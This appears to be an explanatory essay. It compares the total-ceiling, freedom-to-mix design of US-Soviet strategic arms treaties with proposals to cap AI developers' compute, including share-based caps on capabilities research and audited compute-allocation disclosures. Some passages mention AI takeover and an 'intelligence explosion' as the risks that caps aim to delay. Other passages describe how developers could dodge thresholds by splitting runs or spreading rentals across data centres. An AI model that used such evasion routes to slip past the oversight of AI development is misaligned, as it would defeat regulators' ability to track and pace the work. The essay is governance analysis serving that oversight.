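# Total ceilings with freedom to mix in strategic arms treaties as a precedent for caps on AI compute

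## The treaties and the terms

Strategic arms treaties limited the nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, could deliver to each other's homelands. The two governments signed six of them between 1972 and 2010, and the last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Most of them capped each side's total number of missiles, bombers or warheads and let it choose, within bounds that varied from treaty to treaty, how many of each kind to keep. Some people now propose a similar limit for artificial intelligence. It would cap the total computing that a company or country uses to develop AI over a period and let the developer divide it among projects. No such limit is in force.

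The United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to want limits on their weapons. During the first round of talks, from 1969 to 1972, the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 long-range land-based missiles to about 1,500 while the United States was fitting several warheads to each of its own, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. New missile defences threatened to push both build-ups further. A limit made the other side's future force easier to predict, and the two governments wrote in the preamble to START I that they hoped it would reduce the risk of war.

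### Missiles, bombers and warheads

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, climbs on its rockets and then falls towards a target on another continent. The 1979 treaty, SALT II, defined "intercontinental" as a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, according to the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) makes the same kind of flight from a submarine.

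A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles, which are small pilotless craft that fly on wings for most of the way. SALT II lists the existing types by name (the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev). It also covers any future type that could do the same job and any bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. It sets no minimum range for the aircraft themselves. In arms control, ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers are together called "delivery vehicles".

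A launcher is the silo, heavy vehicle or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. According to a treaty commentary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the 41 American missile submarines of 1972 had 16 launchers each, 656 in total. A launcher is separate from its missile, which a crew can remove and store. Some treaties limit only one of the two, while others limit both.

A warhead is the nuclear explosive. On a ballistic missile, each warhead travels inside its own reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped container that protects it from heat as it comes back through the atmosphere, so an inspector can count the warheads by counting the cones. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) carries several, each able to hit a different target. The United States had added no missiles since 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, yet MIRVs gave it the lead in warheads.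 By May 1979 one side or the other had flight-tested an ICBM with ten reentry vehicles and an SLBM with fourteen, and SALT II made those numbers the maximum. By then, a count of missiles alone could understate the number of warheads by a factor of ten or more.

The Soviet Union had bigger missiles than the United States. SALT II classed an ICBM as "heavy" if its launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can send towards a target) exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM then in service. American officials feared that heavy ICBMs, with many warheads each, could destroy US missiles in their silos, so the later treaties have separate provisions for them.

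"Deployed" roughly means ready for use, but its exact meaning changed between treaties. Under START I, a deployed ICBM was one that sat in a deployed launcher or that the parties *considered* to sit there, in the words of the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*. As a result, after the United States deactivated its Peacekeeper ICBM, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers, according to the US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010). Under New START, a launcher was deployed only if it actually had a missile in it, with exceptions for test and training launchers. So when an American submarine went into a long overhaul and crews unloaded its missiles, the missiles left the total for deployed weapons, while the empty tubes stayed in a second, larger total that also covered non-deployed launchers.

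### The six agreements

The first agreement, the Interim Agreement, was mostly a freeze. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 26 May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), for a term of five years. It left out bombers, banned new ICBM silos and held each side near the missile numbers it already had, so the limits were unequal. Each side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers. The United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 by giving up 54 older ICBM launchers, which would have left it with 1,000 ICBMs and the same total of 1,710. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950.

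SALT II replaced the unequal freeze with equal totals. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed the main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974, and Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the finished treaty in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250 from 1981, and gave each "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates". Within that total, the treaty set three lower ceilings, each nested inside the one above. The highest, 1,320, covered both MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, though some summaries omit the bombers.

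The United States never ratified SALT II. Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and each government then promised to keep to the terms as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan ended the American promise in May 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of breaking its own. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts these events.

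The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, was the first of these agreements to limit total warheads as well as delivery vehicles. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, gave each side seven years to reduce its forces in three steps. The warhead ceiling was 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. These ceilings applied to *attributed* warheads, meaning that the parties counted an agreed number for each missile or bomber, regardless of how many it actually carried. The treaty took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited strategic weapons, first had to ratify the treaty and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear arms.

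START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, would have gone furthest in restricting the mix of weapons each side could keep. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *START II Treaty* (1995), its second phase would have banned heavy ICBMs and any ICBM with more than one warhead, but still allowed multiple warheads on submarine-launched missiles. The treaty never entered into force. In the US Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), the Bush administration blames Russia for tying its ratification to the survival of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 limit on missile defences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy organisation, dates the end of START II to 2002, when Russia pulled out in response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

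By contrast, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, also called the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), set only one limit, a range of 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012, and did not limit delivery vehicles. "There is no longer the need to narrowly regulate every step we each take," George W. Bush told the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, American negotiators had refused any counting rules that would force the United States to destroy what it took out of service, and wanted to be able to put warheads back.

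New START, signed in April 2010, kept the freedom to mix and brought back the rules. The treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) sets three ceilings: 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It sets no sublimits and gives each party the right "to determine for itself the composition and structure" of its force. Both sides announced that they had met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. They extended the treaty once, by the five years its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the chronology in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

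The table gives the ceilings for each side. The figures are those of the treaty texts, or of the commentary for SALT I.

| Agreement | Signature | Legal fate | Main ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | Took effect in 1972 with a five-year term | No new ICBM silos; up to 710 (US) or 950 (Soviet) submarine launchers, with any above 656 or 740 replacing older launchers |
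| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never ratified; the US ended its voluntary observance in 1986 | 2,400 delivery vehicles, then 2,250; within these 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles; within these 1,200 MIRVed missile launchers; within these 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | In force 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles, including 154 heavy ICBMs; 6,000 attributed warheads, including 4,900 on ICBMs and SLBMs, 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs; 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight |
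| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never in force | 3,800–4,250 attributed warheads, then 3,000–3,500; in the second phase 1,700–1,750 on SLBMs and none on MIRVed ICBMs |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | 24 May 2002 | In force until New START replaced it on 5 February 2011 | 1,700–2,200 strategic warheads |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | In force 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed delivery vehicles; 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers |

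The Moscow Treaty was due to expire in 2012, but Article XIV of New START terminated it on the day New START took effect. Some reference works, including the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), give 2012 as the year it lapsed.

The warhead figures in the last column were counted in different ways. Under START I, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry sixteen or more weapons. The Moscow Treaty had no common definition, so the United States included the bomber weapons stored at its bomber bases and Russia left its own out. Under New START, the parties counted the reentry vehicles on their deployed missiles, plus one warhead for each deployed bomber. The fall from 6,000 to 1,550, which the Arms Control Association puts at 74 percent, therefore reflects both a deep cut and a change in counting method. The cut itself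 is not in doubt, since each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its delivery vehicles before START I.

### Compute, training and inference

In AI, compute means computing work. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and its developers find useful values for them by repeatedly running data through the model on specialised chips and adjusting the numbers. The most direct measure of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, is a cruder measure.

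The conversion between chip-hours and operations depends on the chip. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days use 24 million chip-hours and perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. A chip twice as fast would do the same work in half the chip-hours, so a fixed limit on chip-hours allows more operations as hardware improves.

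A training run is one such process of adjustment, ending in a model that the developer can use or build on. The largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question or write code. Training and inference can use the same chips, and an owner can switch a cluster between them by changing the software.

The treaties limited a stock, the number of launchers or warheads a country had on a given day. Chip-hours measure use over time, so a ceiling on the compute a company uses in a year would be closer to a limit on fuel burned than to a limit on the number of vehicles.

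Where each kind of weapon has its own ceiling, an observer can compare the number of silos with the silo limit and the number of submarine tubes with the tube limit. A single total with freedom to mix has no such separate limits, so a change at one site doesn't show whether the total has changed. If a missile base holds fewer warheads than it did last year, the country may have cut its force or moved the warheads to submarines. Similarly, if a data centre stops a large training run, its owner may have given up the work or divided it among smaller runs elsewhere.

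## Capping an organisation's total compute instead of single training runs

Most compute rules now in law apply to one model at a time. A developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on legal duties. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets this per-run threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for violations, but they can still train the model.

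The threshold of 10^26 operations is a rough proxy for danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that no research had found models to become especially dangerous at that level. Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, picked the figure because it would cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

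### Splitting work below the line

The cluster of ten thousand chips from the previous section performs 10^25 operations in about eleven and a half days. Ten such runs, one after another, take 116 days and add up to 10^26 operations. A single run of that size would reach California's threshold, but each of the ten is only a tenth of that size, so the owner has no duties under it. In a year the cluster could do 31 of these runs, which add up to more than three times the threshold.

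Ten models trained on 10^25 operations each are generally weaker than one trained on 10^26. If the ten are unrelated, the threshold has arguably worked, since nobody has built the big model. The problem arises when a developer can carry the gains from one run into the next, or get them without a large run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, sort the ways of doing this into four categories. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Model reuse includes distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one and so gets much of the old model's ability for less compute. Model expansion means enlarging a trained model instead of starting from nothing. The fourth category is inference, where a developer gives a finished model more compute when it answers, so that it reasons for longer.

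OpenAI's o1 models of 2024 worked in that last way. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, yet it beat many of the largest models of the time at coding and mathematics.

Training compute is hard to define even for one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute that generated the training data, the part of a run that failed and restarted, or an experimental technique that yielded no gain. They add that if a model keeps learning after release, all the compute that runs it might count as training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also trace loopholes to such ambiguities and propose seven accounting principles, intended partly to avoid penalising developers for safety work. A cap on total compute removes several of these questions, because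 failed runs, data generation and dead ends all happen on the developer's chips and all count. Learning after release remains a problem, since the same chip-hours serve a customer and improve the model.

A regulator could also look for split runs directly. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist define "compute structuring" as dividing or altering work to avoid regulation, and argue that cloud providers could probably detect it. Detection would help against a developer that splits one job into ten pieces, but it would do little to limit a developer that runs ten separate experiments.

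Developers use experiments to find better algorithms. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project research group, writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a "software overhang" builds up if a rule delays large runs but leaves research alone. The developer accumulates improvements it hasn't yet used, which a rival may steal in the meantime, and its next permitted run makes a sudden jump. This is the main reason to count all research compute and not just the compute of the final run.

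### A stricter line for each run

Lowering the threshold shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) carries a draft treaty whose *Article IV* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, where post-training means further training of an existing model. Countries would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to an international agency before starting them and hand over the training code. If the agency didn't reply or ask for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval or report.

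Article IV would prohibit all ten runs in the example, but it sets no limit on a developer's total compute. A developer could still do a hundred runs of 10^24, which also add up to 10^26. The agency would know about these and could pause a whole class of runs if monitoring found worrying abilities. The developer could also do a thousand runs just under 10^22, about 10^25 in all, without telling anyone. The treaty's notes cite START I and its totals, but Article IV's limit is like a cap on the warheads on each missile with no cap on the number of missiles.

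### Counting the whole organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They mention a variant that counts only spending on compute. Splitting a large run into ten small ones with the same total compute would use about as much chip time, so it wouldn't bring a developer below the threshold. Spending on experiments and failed runs would also count, and nobody would have to assign it to a particular model.

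This is a trigger for duties, not a ceiling. A developer that spends $2 billion would face the same duties as one that spends $50 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what those duties should be, but sketch a range from public disclosure to the kind of licensing and constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements, for example with the common-control tests of banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. That seems right for subsidiaries, but not for purchases from a truly independent company. A rule in dollars handles those better than a count of the developer's own chip-hours, since buying training data still counts as spending.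 Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to cheap models, which firms spending far less than $1 billion could build, and they say they have no very good answer to that.

### Limits on the share used for research

Two designs from the AI Futures Project go further and restrict what the developer may do with its compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, would require a company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research. That leaves no more than 5 percent for capabilities R&D, the work that makes its systems more capable. The authors assume that the safety research would speed up capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities R&D would.

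With minimums, nobody has to define capabilities R&D. Customers are outside parties, so an auditor can check that they exist. For the safety share, the company would publish its code and results by default. It could still do capabilities work with that share, but it would pay for the compute and its competitors would get the findings for free. The proposed minimum starts at 5 percent and rises once the arrangement works.

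Compute used to serve customers can still end up supporting the developer's own training. An outside company could use the developer's model to produce training data and sell it back, or the developer could train on its logs of customer traffic. The authors would prohibit both.

In November, two members of the group proposed a direct cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that cuts the share of its compute devoted to capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent. The table shows the breakdown. Its figures add up to 100 percent only if customer traffic later used for training is counted as a separate category. That category's 1 percent in the last column is the difference between the 20 percent total and the 19 percent for R&D.

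| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips but sells more of their time and does more safety work. The blog version, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), sets the cap at 15 percent from January 2027 and roughly estimates that this would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the research on their successors, by a year. Larsen and Dean doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

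A cap on a share is looser than the ceilings in the arms treaties because the amount it allows grows with the company's total compute. START I's warhead ceiling didn't rise if a country built more missiles. Going from 66 to 20 percent cuts capabilities compute by about 70 percent at first, but if the company then expands to 3.3 times its original computing power, 20 percent of the new total equals what 66 percent used to be. Dean and Larsen's example also counts idle chips in the total, so a company could lower its reported share by installing chips and leaving them switched off, unless the rules excluded them. An absolute limit in chip-hours or operations would avoid both problems. The August post lists absolute limits as an option, though its own proposal uses percentages.

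### From job logs to an audited figure

Checking such a cap requires what Dean and Larsen call verified compute allocation disclosures. First, the company keeps an internal database of every job on every chip, measured in chip-hours. Each job is classed as R&D, inference for outside customers, inference for the company's own staff and systems, or monitoring. One entry in their mock-up is an R&D job by a user called "mchen" that took 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips and ran a named training script on a named dataset.

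The other details depend on the type. An entry for customer inference records the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed, and whether the traffic is used for training. It includes a transcript unless the customer's contract bars the company from keeping data. When a job starts other jobs or AI agents, the entry links to them so a reviewer can trace research that one AI system has started through another.

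Next the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI and human classifiers to sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work is any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. It covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. The four types in the log therefore don't match the lines of the published breakdown. For example, an internal coding assistant would count as capabilities work when it helped with a training experiment, but as non-capabilities work when it helped with a safety test that had little wider use.

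Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, and they consider the exact line unimportant as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work on the other side of it. That condition is hard to meet because a company's own staff know best whether a project will help the next model, and they have a reason to put doubtful cases on the permitted side. The broad definition reduces this problem by counting mixed projects as capabilities work, but it also makes a cap more restrictive for safety researchers whose findings happen to be useful for capabilities.

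After estimating how much compute sat idle, the company would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. It would give the breakdown, the method, the conversion ratios between chips, and the estimated error, including any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then, as soon as possible, in financial reports or another channel where a false figure brings real liability.

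Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen say this basic version is not robust enough to confirm a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. The risks they list are deception by executives, conspiracies hidden from the leadership, and misclassification without an explicit lie. They claim that extra measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. Nobody has run the scheme, so the 6 percent is a design estimate, and Larsen and Dean write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

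### Whether every slowdown rule needs such accounts

Lifland argues, with "medium" confidence, that almost any rule meant to slow AI needs verified compute accounts, even if the rule never mentions compute. He exempts the extreme option of switching the chips off. He reasons that a company can cheat on any other such rule by using chips that nobody is watching. Auditors therefore have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that there are no others. Suppose a rule forbids a company to use its newest model for AI research until the model is some months old. Logs showing that the model was absent from one cluster prove little if the company has another cluster that isn't in the logs.

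Much of this is hard to dispute, but the argument supports a list of all the chips more strongly than it supports the full accounts. For example, a limit could apply to the model itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (November 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An examiner who has the model can measure its perplexity without knowing about the company's other computing, but does need to know that the company isn't training a better model elsewhere. A complete inventory and a check for large unreported runs would be enough for that, and nobody would have to decide whether a given experiment was safety work.

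In August, Lifland's colleagues wrote that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. The company would still have to keep accounts, but it might not need an auditor. By 18 November, Larsen and Dean were writing that nearly every approach "strongly benefits" from the disclosures, which is easier to defend than Lifland's "required".

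It is also not settled that a compute cap is the best rule to attach to the accounts. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026; the usernames of Lifland and Dean) rates caps as "similarly good or slightly better" than making companies wait before they use new models for research. Politics aside, it favours combining the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. The post replies to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who prefers to block the internal use of new models.

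### The general-purpose objection

The sharpest criticism of counting AI at all is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. One model can write a legal brief, a phishing email and part of a protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They argue that states are instead competing over chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to their closing note, Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section making this argument, and they edited it.

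A cap on capabilities R&D doesn't restrict inference for customers, whether the model is writing a legal brief or a phishing email. It therefore doesn't address misuse, and enforcing it doesn't involve separating good uses from bad ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish research and training from serving customers, which is harder than counting missile silos but much easier than judging the purpose of every answer. Arms negotiators also dealt with equipment that had other uses. Heavy bombers can carry conventional bombs, but SALT II and the later START treaties counted them anyway.

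Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also relies on counting. They want strict export controls on chips and on cloud access to them, and enforcing these controls requires knowing who has how many chips. Since November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the US Commerce Department has required suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Regulators who can count chips for that purpose can also count them for a ceiling on an organisation's total compute.

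Two parts of the objection still hold. First, an export rule restricts the seller and needs no cooperation from the buyer, whereas a mutual ceiling requires each government to let the other check the chips it already owns. Second, the same chips can be used to serve customers or to do research, so inspectors can't tell from a count of chips how much research is being done. Both are bigger problems for a treaty with China than for a domestic cap, because a government can demand a domestic company's logs and punish it for falsifying them.

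Dodge and Hochberg also make a political argument. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American firms to the terms, and they think China gains from any slowdown because it is behind. The reply to the second point rests on the size of the American lead in chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the United States ahead of China by nine to one in AI compute and thinks slowing down may reduce the country's overall speed little or not at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. On that view, slower American labs would also give Chinese ones less to copy. These estimates come from people who broadly favour the option of slowing down, and don't cover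 whether China would respect an agreement.

### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government limits the total compute that its own AI developers may use. The rules in force, like California's, set per-run thresholds that trigger duties but don't forbid anything. Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and the Straits Times expects him to clash with the Congress that Democrats won in November's midterm elections. Some lawmakers want a dedicated Senate committee on AI.

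Talks between governments have been about things other than a numerical cap on compute. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, and official accounts mentioned dialogue and cooperation. Xi stressed that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, policy researcher Bharath Reddy thought that channels for reporting AI incidents were the most feasible next step, followed by common methods for testing models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found on a trip to Washington that people wanted a larger lead over China before accepting any slowdown, but nobody could tell her how large.

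The companies that have asked for a slower pace mostly don't ask for compute caps. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for a federal law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would prefer to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, instead of capping computing power. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. The Institute for Progress in Washington comes closer to a compute rule. It would set thresholds for risky automated research and give companies that pass one incentives to move compute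 and staff into other work, such as serving customers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one yet knows what "pacing" AI means or how to enforce it.

Legislation is still more likely to set per-run thresholds than total caps. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, claims that Anthropic is lobbying Congress for a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he says would cover small firms. The claim appears in a Korean opinion column, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, and is unconfirmed. The column puts today's leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times that threshold.

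The US government has been more willing to limit other people's compute. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, says that Commerce Department lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority to license computing power. Under the November rule, the department claims that authority, even over machines abroad. Existing providers have ninety days to get licences. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, and describes the threshold of 760 H100s as applying to each data centre, so a Chinese developer that rented 700 from each of several might stay below it at every one.

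## How a total ceiling with freedom to mix works

A total ceiling with freedom to mix is a cap on a sum. The parties agree which items count, how much each one adds, and what the maximum total is. Each party may then choose any combination that stays within that total. A sublimit is a lower cap on part of the sum, such as land-based missiles.

Suppose a party has *a* ICBM launchers, *b* submarine launchers and *c* bombers. A ceiling of 2,000 requires *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 2,000, and a sublimit of 800 on ICBMs adds *a* ≤ 800. If each bomber counted double, the first condition would become *a* + *b* + 2*c* ≤ 2,000, and a party that gave up one bomber could add two missile launchers.

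A party's freedom to mix depends on how far the sum of the sublimits exceeds the total. Suppose a total of 100 covers two kinds of item. With no sublimits, a party can have anything from 0 to 100 of each. With a sublimit of 60 on each, a party that uses its whole total must have between 40 and 60 of each. With a sublimit of 50 on each, it must have exactly 50 of each, and the total adds no restriction beyond the sublimits.

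### Why the two sides did not match weapon for weapon

The American and Soviet forces were too different for negotiators to give each kind of weapon its own limit, the same for both sides. The figures that the governments exchanged when they signed SALT II in June 1979 show this.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
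| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

If the limit for each kind had been set at the larger force, each side could have had up to 2,921 delivery vehicles, more than either had. If it had been set at the smaller force, each side could have had only 1,866, and the United States would have had to scrap 417 bombers, and the Soviet Union 344 silos and 294 submarine launchers.

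Weapons of the same kind also differed in how many warheads they could carry. In the SALT II text on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States promises to put no more than three warheads on its Minuteman III ICBM. The Soviet RS-20, also an ICBM, had flown with ten.

Trading one kind against another was also difficult. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Vladivostok, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted a limit on Soviet heavy missiles to balance one on the planned American B-1 bomber. He conceded that the choice between 200 and 300 heavy missiles with MIRVs "would make no difference as regards the strategic equation", but said that a limit would help politically in the United States. Kissinger was bargaining, so he had a reason to play down the limit's strategic importance. The accord set no separate limit on heavy missiles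 or the B-1, and counted missiles and bombers toward one total.

A total ceiling still needs a rule for how much each weapon counts, and the Vladivostok negotiators mostly counted each launcher or bomber as one. The exception was a bomber with long-range missiles. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal gave Kissinger draft terms under which each air-launched missile with a range above 600 kilometres would count as one toward the ceiling.

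### From one-way replacement to free choice

The 1972 agreement allowed very little mixing. Because it banned new silos and let submarine launchers replace older launchers one for one, a party could shift launchers from land to sea but not back. The text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required a party to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began sea trials.

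The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* counts 1,618 Soviet silos under the freeze. With submarine launchers, the Soviet total was 2,358, against 1,710 for the United States. The United States could move 54 launchers from land to submarines, or 3 percent of its total, and the Soviet Union 210, or 9 percent. The 54 American launchers held Titan II missiles, which *The Aftermath of SALT* says the United States could exchange for three more submarines. It never did, and in 1979 it still had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers. The Soviet Union used its whole allowance, and by 1979 it had 950 submarine launchers and 220 fewer silos than the freeze allowed.

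The parties also disagreed about whose submarines counted toward the total. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, declared in May 1972 that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. He said the Soviet Union would have the right to build more if the allies went beyond what they already had or were building. Gerard Smith, his American counterpart, rejected the claim twice, so the agreement went into force with the question unresolved.

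SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, both on land and at sea. The exclusion of bombers and the American lead in MIRVs partly offset this, but many in Washington disliked the Soviet advantage. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recalls that the imbalance deeply concerned him, but says he supported the agreement because Nixon had committed to modernising American forces.

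When the U.S. Congress (1972) approved the Interim Agreement, it added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson. The amendment urged the president to seek a treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The film's narrator goes a little too far in saying that it required the next treaty to be equal. A president could have ignored the amendment, but would then have had to bring an unequal treaty back to the same Senate.

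According to the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, the Vladivostok accord was based on "equality and equal security" and limited each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. In remarks held by the Ford Library, Ford said these ceilings were well below the force levels otherwise expected, a comparison that depends on a forecast. Given the forces of 1979, a ceiling of 2,400 would have required the Soviet Union to remove 104 vehicles and allowed the United States to add 117.

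A free mix also needs a rule for new kinds of weapon, or a party could get around the total by inventing one. The Ford Library's *Fact Sheet on Vladivostok SALT Negotiations* says the 2,400 would include systems either side might deploy later, such as mobile ICBMs or ICBMs dropped from aircraft. Existing weapons caused more trouble, and according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the sides spent years disagreeing about how to treat cruise missiles and whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber and so counted towards the 2,400.

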